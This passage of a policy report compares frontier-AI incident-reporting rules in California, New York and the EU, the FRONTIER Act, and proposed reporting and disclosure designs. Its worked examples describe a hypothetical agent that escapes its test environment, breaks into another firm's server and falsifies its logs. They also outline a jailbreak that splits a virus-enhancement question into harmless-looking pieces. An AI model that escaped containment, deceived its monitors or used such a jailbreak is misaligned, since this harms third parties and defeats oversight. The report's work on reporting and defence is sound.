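| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
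| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A finding that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved |
| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Confidential, but with no blanket exemption |
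| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has to report, and what a fine would cost

An operation is a single arithmetic step in training a model. California and New York both count operations used in later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the two states' threshold, so it covers more models.

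Every developer above the threshold in California and New York must report incidents, but only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, can be fined for not reporting. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers therefore has to report incidents but faces no penalty if it doesn't.

The state fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. If a report might delay a profitable launch by a week, the possible state fine gives a developer little reason to send it, although the prospect of a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might give it more.

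California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission fine a developer that answers a request for information incompletely. This is closer to the American rule for nuclear operators, which helped the NRC penalise FirstEnergy.

### What counts as an incident

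California and New York both base their definitions on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

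A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

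Only the last of these can happen without any harm. The condition on stolen weights is especially hard to justify, because a thief could copy a dangerous model today and use it months later, and neither law would require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

In the EU, a "serious incident" involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deadlines most often quoted for the AI Act come from Article 73, the only article Wei and Heim cite. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and requires reports to national regulators. Developers of the most powerful models report under Article 55, which requires them to tell the AI Office without undue delay but sets no deadline in days.

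Under the code, signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights. They must report even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused the event. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

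California and New York require much less in a report, which must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer may amend the report when it learns more, but neither law requires it to explain the cause, whereas nuclear operators must do so within 60 days. New York's office can write rules that require further information after an incident.

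### Risks from models still inside the company

Developers often use a new model internally, for instance to write software or run experiments, for weeks or months before they sell it. California and New York require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Developers have considerable freedom over these summaries. In California, a company can set a different schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the company tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York's office has to agree to any change to the schedule. Neither law specifies how long or detailed a summary must be, so a company could reduce a 100-page assessment to one page.

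A duty to summarise assessments might also tempt a company not to make any. Both laws address this indirectly by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, though it writes the commitments itself.

The EU code requires more detail but usually sets later deadlines. Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it prepares a Safety and Security Model Report that describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time of release, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to provide the full report. If the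 company later has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, it must update the report.

The AI Office does not approve the report, so a release can go ahead while officials are still reading it. But the officials receive the developer's evidence as well as its conclusion, and FirstEnergy's regulators lacked such evidence in 2001. The American summaries could warn officials months earlier about a model that the company has no immediate plans to sell. A government that wanted early warnings with enough detail to check them would need to combine the European and American approaches.

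### Who may see the material

California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use material from their public-records laws. Officials can withhold a report without showing that it contains trade secrets. California must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers risk assessments reported under section 1421 of the law, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, though a cautious company might ask the new office to confirm that reading in a rule.

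California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York may pass on both the reports and the summaries, and its office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Neither state promises leniency in return for a report. A federal agency that received a copy would also have to apply federal public-records law, because a state exemption does not bind it.

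In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality. It protects trade secrets and source code, public and national security, and the integrity of investigations. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

Article 78 still leaves several ways for information to travel:

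- The Commission and national authorities can exchange it and issue warnings.
- Companies must still provide information that national criminal law requires.
- Regulators outside the EU can receive it if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.
- Outside experts who help the AI Office can see it, and the same duty of secrecy binds them.

Journalists and others can also request the documents under the EU's general law on public access. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, but it must consider whether an overriding public interest favours release. A developer's reports are therefore less certain to stay confidential in the EU than in California.

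The EU's approach is better in one important respect, because it expressly preserves the power to warn. California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and allows it to pass them to other officials. But the law sets out no procedure for alerting another developer whose model may have the same flaw, which is the kind of warning the helicopter operators near Reagan National Airport needed.

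### An agent gets out during a test

Suppose a developer is testing a new agent internally in 2027. On day 0, its engineers discover that the agent left its test environment and broke into another firm's server. Nobody was hurt, and the cleanup cost $20,000. The developer counts as large in both California and New York, its model is above all three computing thresholds, and the developer has signed the EU code.

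In California and New York, the developer probably has no incident to report. Nobody stole the model's weights, nobody was injured, and $20,000 is far below $1 billion. If the agent only used a network connection that somebody had left open, it did not deceive its developer either.

Suppose that on day 10 the engineers find that the agent had falsified its logs to hide what it did. A test of hacking skills is not designed to elicit this kind of deception against the developer's monitoring, so the exclusion for tests probably does not apply. But the developer must still decide whether the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and neither law specifies how to measure this. One company might see an easy break-in as proof that the agent could do something much worse, while another might treat it as a bug.

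If the behaviour does qualify, the New York report is due on day 13, 72 hours after the engineers had enough facts for a reasonable belief. The California report is most naturally due on day 25, because the clock starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, although a strict official might count from the escape and expect the report by day 15. If the company's lawyers argued about the logs until day 20, New York's deadline would not change. In California, the developer could claim that it discovered a critical incident only when the lawyers finished, and report on day 35. New York's wording, which resembles the trigger in the EPA's Audit Policy, is better because legal review does not extend the deadline.

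The EU code could require a report by day 5 even if the agent deceived nobody. The code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could argue that a $20,000 break-in was not serious. If the server held personal data, the incident might also breach EU law on fundamental rights, with a report due by day 15. Whether the company must report at all is also in doubt, because the agent is unreleased and the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market.

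| What the developer learns | California | New York | EU, for code signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the agent broke in through an open connection | No incident report | No incident report | Day 5, if the breach is serious |
| Day 0: the server held personal data | No incident report | No incident report | Day 15, if the agent's actions breached fundamental rights law |
| Day 10: the agent falsified its logs | Day 25, or day 15 on a strict reading, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | Day 13, on the same condition | No separate deadline |
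| A risk assessment covers the escape | Next summary, normally within three months | Next summary, normally within three months | Model Report at release |

Either state would most likely learn of the escape from the quarterly summary. Even that is uncertain, because the laws do not define "internal use", and a company might say that it was testing the agent rather than using it. An employee who assesses such risks could go to California's attorney general and be protected from retaliation, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

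None of these duties requires the developer to tell the firm whose server the agent entered, though other laws, such as those on personal data, might. The Services Australia breach showed that the victim may have the greatest need to know.

### What is public so far

Very little is public about how these duties work in practice, and New York's have not begun. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the AI Office appeared to have published how many incident reports, internal-use summaries or Model Reports it had received. It is not publicly known whether developers reported any of the year's agent incidents under SB 53. Many may not have qualified, for the same reasons as the escape in the example.

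No fine under SB 53 appears to be public either. The lack of public fines is slightly more informative than the lack of public reports, because California's attorney general can collect a fine only by suing, and lawsuits are normally public. The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. No request to a developer under these powers appears to be public, but the Commission can request information without announcing it, so it is unclear whether it has sent any.

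From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information combined and the names removed. The first report should provide some evidence, but a low count would be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that no model did anything dangerous, that developers failed to report, or that the definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

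The attorney general must publish a separate annual summary of employees' reports. If employees described several serious dangers in a year when companies reported none, legislators would have good reason to ask why. New York's first report is not due until 2028.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would create a federal reporting duty and could replace large parts of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

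The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident much as California does, but drops California's injury requirement for two kinds of incident. Any theft of a model's weights or "loss of control" of the model would count. The escape in the example might therefore be reportable even if the agent had not tampered with its logs. The bill's definitions do not cover loss of control, so a developer could still argue that an agent its staff shut down within minutes was never out of control.

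Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill, gives the deadline as 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Large developers would also have to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face assessments by government-licensed organisations. Audits could uncover unreported incidents, which neither state's law does much to detect.

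The July version of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep generally applicable laws and states' rules for companies that deploy AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, even though the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the federal reports.

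Trahan changed her position on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes her new outline, under which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The outcome would depend heavily on whether officials compared whole laws or single provisions. If the new text kept the July definition and the 72-hour deadline, it would replace California's incident rule, which would be weaker on both points. The state's internal-use summaries might remain, depending on what the federal version required.

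States can also avoid duplicate reports without a federal override. Both state laws let the state accept compliance with a federal rule, or even a guidance document, that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer could then follow the federal rule instead, though New York would still require a copy of each report when the developer sends it to the federal government.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the sponsors have since split over the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, when any bill that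 has not passed must start again. A new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

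## Proposed designs for a channel between AI developers and governments

Researchers started designing ways for AI developers to report dangers to governments before California or New York had a law on the subject. Their proposals cover more than those laws do, including what to tell rival developers and what officials should do with a report. Companies and governments have since adopted parts of these designs, but nobody appears to have built a complete one.

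### Different details for different recipients

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2024 that developers report three kinds of information and limit who receives each.

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and methods, upcoming training runs, expected uses | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, near misses, signs of dangerous abilities | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
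| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, staff screening, and cases in which these procedures failed | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

An appendix on biology proposes, for example, that only governments would learn which biological data a developer had used to train a model. Governments, rivals and outside experts would all learn whether the model could tell someone how to obtain or make a dangerous pathogen, and which papers the developer had left out of the training data to prevent this. In cybersecurity, developers would report any break-in that reached a model's weights, whereas California and New York require a report only if the break-in leads to death or injury.

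Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary between these categories is not always clear. A new way to make a model behave safely is a safeguard, but it may also be a selling point that the developer wants to keep from competitors.

To discourage free-riding, only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. Rivals could get some reports without the sender's name, but officials with good enough security would always know who sent them. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that each developer pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as it reports in good faith. They leave the timing of reports open. Developers might report a set number of days before release, or whenever a model crosses a risk threshold.

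The EU's code of practice comes closest to this design on the government side, because its Model Reports contain test results and describe safeguards. Among developers, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers many of the same subjects and also serves only those that take part. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that the details of how the companies use the agreement are unclear. No developer appears to have paid a deposit.

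### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) focused on what happens after someone reports a dual-use capability, which is one that could help both attackers and defenders, such as skill at finding software flaws. After interviewing 66 experts, they concluded that people had too many reasons not to tell the US government about such capabilities, and that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as models that deceive their operators.

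They based their solution loosely on the private reporting of software flaws. The system has three roles:

- Finders discover the capability. They may be the developer's own staff, hired testers, independent researchers or government evaluators.
- A coordinator, preferably inside the government, receives the evidence, judges how serious it is and passes on the reports that matter.
- Defenders reduce the danger. They include government agencies, AI companies, and businesses such as DNA manufacturers, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

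Defenders have time to prepare only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. The coordinator therefore has to control the order in which people find out.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that, partway through training, proves very good at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can fix them. In the scenario, a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks achieve very little because of these fixes.

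The story is optimistic about how quickly operators can repair their systems, but parts of it came true in 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to network defenders, the June executive order planned similar early access, and the Treasury set up its Gold Eagle clearing house.

The United States still lacks the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint. They also wanted Congress to strengthen the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No federal law or regulation requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. In October 2026, three US agencies published practices that invite voluntary reports, but mainly about what an AI agent has done or nearly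 done. They offer little guidance to a developer whose model has a dangerous ability that nobody has used.

A coordinator would also need a clear definition of what developers should report. Many of the experts complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. If developers can't tell what counts, some will overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid blame. Others may report too little because they fear that a report outside the definition would have no legal protection.

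### Separate systems for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim offer a way to choose between designs instead of recommending one. They compared reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. For each system, they recorded its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards.

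The goal affects most of the other choices.

| Choice | A system for learning | A system for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Often a body that cannot punish | Usually a regulator |
| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Events | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
| Company's identity | Often removed before wider sharing | Known to the regulator |
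| Afterwards | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders and penalties |

Governments can depart from these tendencies. But because few systems achieve both goals, Wei and Heim suggest that governments that want both may need a separate system for each.

Multiple reporting systems can confuse companies. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single point of contact would help. The Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency.

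There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes companies' behaviour. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general.

Wei and Heim are less sure that AI developers would take part in a voluntary system like NASA's. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details that investigators would need. They also have almost no unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits, so a government would still have to decide whether a new system for AI was worth paying for.

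### Near misses and early candour

According to Hoefer, the AI governance think tank GovAI recommends in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that governments extend reporting to near misses and find ways to encourage candid, early reports. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely track their own. The October practices have since invited reports of near misses.

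*Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exceed their limits, shows why governments cannot rely on the incidents developers choose to publish. A dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025, two months before any disclosed incident. Nearly all the incidents in the paper also appear to fall outside California's legal definition. *Deviant Machines* calls for a count of the cases developers contained as well as those they did not, because without it nobody can tell what share of escapes safeguards stop.

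Governments could reward companies that report near misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests "good faith" credits with regulators or protection from liability. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, an advocate named Jeanmarie proposes mandatory reporting of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reporting of near misses.

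As with the EPA's Audit Policy, credits for reporting would give developers little incentive unless regulators also penalized failures to report. The credits might also attract trivial reports unless regulators gave more credit for serious near misses.

### Flaws that outsiders find

Independent researchers also find flaws in AI models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 paper by 34 authors on these flaws. Many are "transferable", meaning a trick that works on one model often works on others. But researchers often tell only one developer, or nobody, because they fear legal action and do not know where to report flaws.

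The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, which would list the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, where relevant, an estimate of how often it produces a bad answer. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the form to every affected developer and to others who can help, including government agencies. The center would tell the public about the flaw after a delay, which it could extend if the developers needed more time for a fix. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed their testing rules.

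Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on similar terms. But there is still no shared reporting channel for all developers, and researchers who look for biological or chemical jailbreaks under non-disclosure agreements may not be allowed to use one.

### One finding, from test to publication

Suppose CAISSI is testing an unreleased model from a developer called Alder. The testers split a question about making a virus more dangerous into many harmless-looking pieces. Alder's safeguards let every piece through, and the model helps the testers combine the answers. Rivals use similar safeguards, so the trick probably works on their models, some of which are already on sale. Nobody has been hurt, so neither California nor New York would require an incident report.

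The finding involves a dangerous capability, which would be reported to the clearing house that O'Brien and colleagues propose, and a transferable flaw, which would be reported to Longpre and Appel's proposed centre. The route below combines these two proposals and uses Kolt and colleagues' rules on who should receive which details. The dates are illustrative.

| Day | Recipient | What it receives | What it does not receive |
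|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder and the coordinator | The full method and the model's answers | Nothing is withheld |
| 1 | The lead agency for biological threats | Evidence of what the model can do, and Alder's name | Training details it does not need |
| 3–7 | Each rival whose model fails the same test | The method and its own model's results | Alder's name, test results and launch date |
| 14 | A regulator | The names of developers still selling an unfixed model | The names of those that have fixed theirs |
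| 90 | The public | The type of weakness, the models affected and how long each fix took | The working method |

CAISSI tells Alder and the coordinator at the same time. Alder needs to fix its model, but it has no reason to help its competitors and may think the problem is less serious than the testers do.

To warn the rivals, the coordinator asks CAISSI to try the method on their models and gives the results only to companies whose models fail. Each of these companies learns about its own product and nothing about Alder's. Sending the method to all the rivals would spread instructions for misuse, and they might guess which company had the problem. The testing takes skilled staff, and CAISSI may not have enough, even if its annual budget is $15 million, as Delo reports, rather than the $10 million reported by the Associated Press.

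Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive information makes sense for routine test results, but it would cause harm with urgent warnings. A developer that had stayed out of the system would get no warning, although its customers would be just as exposed. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every affected developer, including foreign ones. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recommends a common format for agent failures so that countries can compare them, and one would help with this kind of finding too.

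The regulator normally hears on day 14, and only about developers that have not fixed a model already on sale. Sometimes it should hear sooner. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives three conditions that together justify escalation before any harm occurs:

- the time left to intervene is short;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

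Time is short because some of the rivals' models are on sale. Developers see users' questions and hospitals see unexplained illness, so neither has the full picture. The remaining condition is whether the model's answers would really help someone make the virus more dangerous. If the lead agency thinks they would, the coordinator should tell the regulator on day 1.

By day 90, the coordinator can publish a general account. It may have to withhold the working method much longer, especially if an affected model has open weights, because people can keep running old copies on their own computers, where the developer cannot fix them.

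### A neutral receiver or a regulator

If Alder refuses to fix its model, a coordinator without legal powers cannot force it to. O'Brien and colleagues respond that the coordinator need not act alone, because it passes the report to defenders and each kind of danger has a lead agency. This works when an agency can protect the target, for example by getting a power company to repair its software. It works less well when the best remedy is to delay the model's release, since the lead agency may have no authority over the developer.

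The other designs deal with this problem differently. Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive reports to have the legal authority to respond. Wei and Heim would leave enforcement to a separate system. The publication date in Longpre and Appel's design gives a developer some reason to act even if nobody can order it to. Extending an existing regime to near misses, as GovAI recommends, would not by itself give the receiver new powers.

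But companies may share less with a body that has power over them. In 2026 California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The investigation may well be justified, but other developers' lawyers will consider it when deciding how much to put in a voluntary report.

Kolt and colleagues propose legal safe harbours, modelled on environmental and financial regulation, so that taking part does not increase a company's liability. They would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting. They share the concern that a duty to disclose results could discourage testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that reporting may work better for risks that reporters share an interest in revealing. Alder's rivals, for instance, would all want to hear about the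 trick, but a developer whose staff had ignored an alarm would be less eager to report that.

Governments could instead rely mainly on compulsion. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting a legal duty after a model's release. It classes frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life-sciences research as "security-critical" sectors, where failures could threaten national security. Mandatory reporting is the stronger approach for deaths and major attacks, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report voluntarily.

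Near misses and early test findings are better suited to a neutral receiver, because a government would struggle to prove that a developer had left out something only the developer's staff had seen. The law should bar the receiver from passing a company's name to enforcement officials except in a few published circumstances, such as a false report or a dangerous flaw left unfixed in a released model. A voluntary report should not replace a compulsory one, because a developer could then report its worst failures only to the more lenient receiver.

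The United States currently has some of the disadvantages of both a regulator and a body without enforcement powers. CAISI cannot order a developer to fix a problem, but the White House reportedly supervises its staff, so developers have reason to treat a report to CAISI almost like a report to a regulator.

### Protecting the stored findings

A database of working attacks on several companies' models would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. It might also stay dangerous longer than a list of software flaws. Software makers can often patch them, but Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix within the model.

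Kolt and colleagues require information security of any recipient and would split material among government agencies, so that a biosecurity agency might receive biological findings and a cybersecurity agency cyber ones. O'Brien and colleagues also want to limit knowledge of a capability to those who need it. The security risk is greatest in Longpre and Appel's centre because its forms explain how to reproduce each flaw, although the public would see sensitive ones only after a delay. Near-miss reports would add to the sensitive material held under any of these designs, and some would describe attacks that almost worked.

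If the records are split by company, an analyst who sees only one company's reports cannot notice that others have the same weakness. A coordinator could keep short descriptions of every finding in one searchable database and store the methods for exploiting the weaknesses separately, under tighter control. A thief who reached the database would learn what kinds of weakness exist, but would still have to work out how to exploit them.

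### When confidentiality hides negligence

A confidential system could also protect a developer that knew about a danger and did nothing. Kolt and colleagues propose having independent auditors help detect false or incomplete reports and letting outside experts see information about risks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests releasing part of the incident data publicly or giving oversight bodies regular reports on trends. O'Brien and colleagues' clearing house would delay publication to give defenders a head start, but an official could use the delay to avoid an awkward question. A fixed publication date, as in the Alder example, would limit that.

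Less secrecy would not always expose more negligence. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Lawmakers can reduce that incentive by protecting the report while leaving the conduct it describes open to investigation. If Alder had known about the trick for six months, nobody could sue it for telling the coordinator, but a regulator could still ask why it had waited. If the coordinator also published how long each fix took, customers could see whether a company had needed two days or two months.
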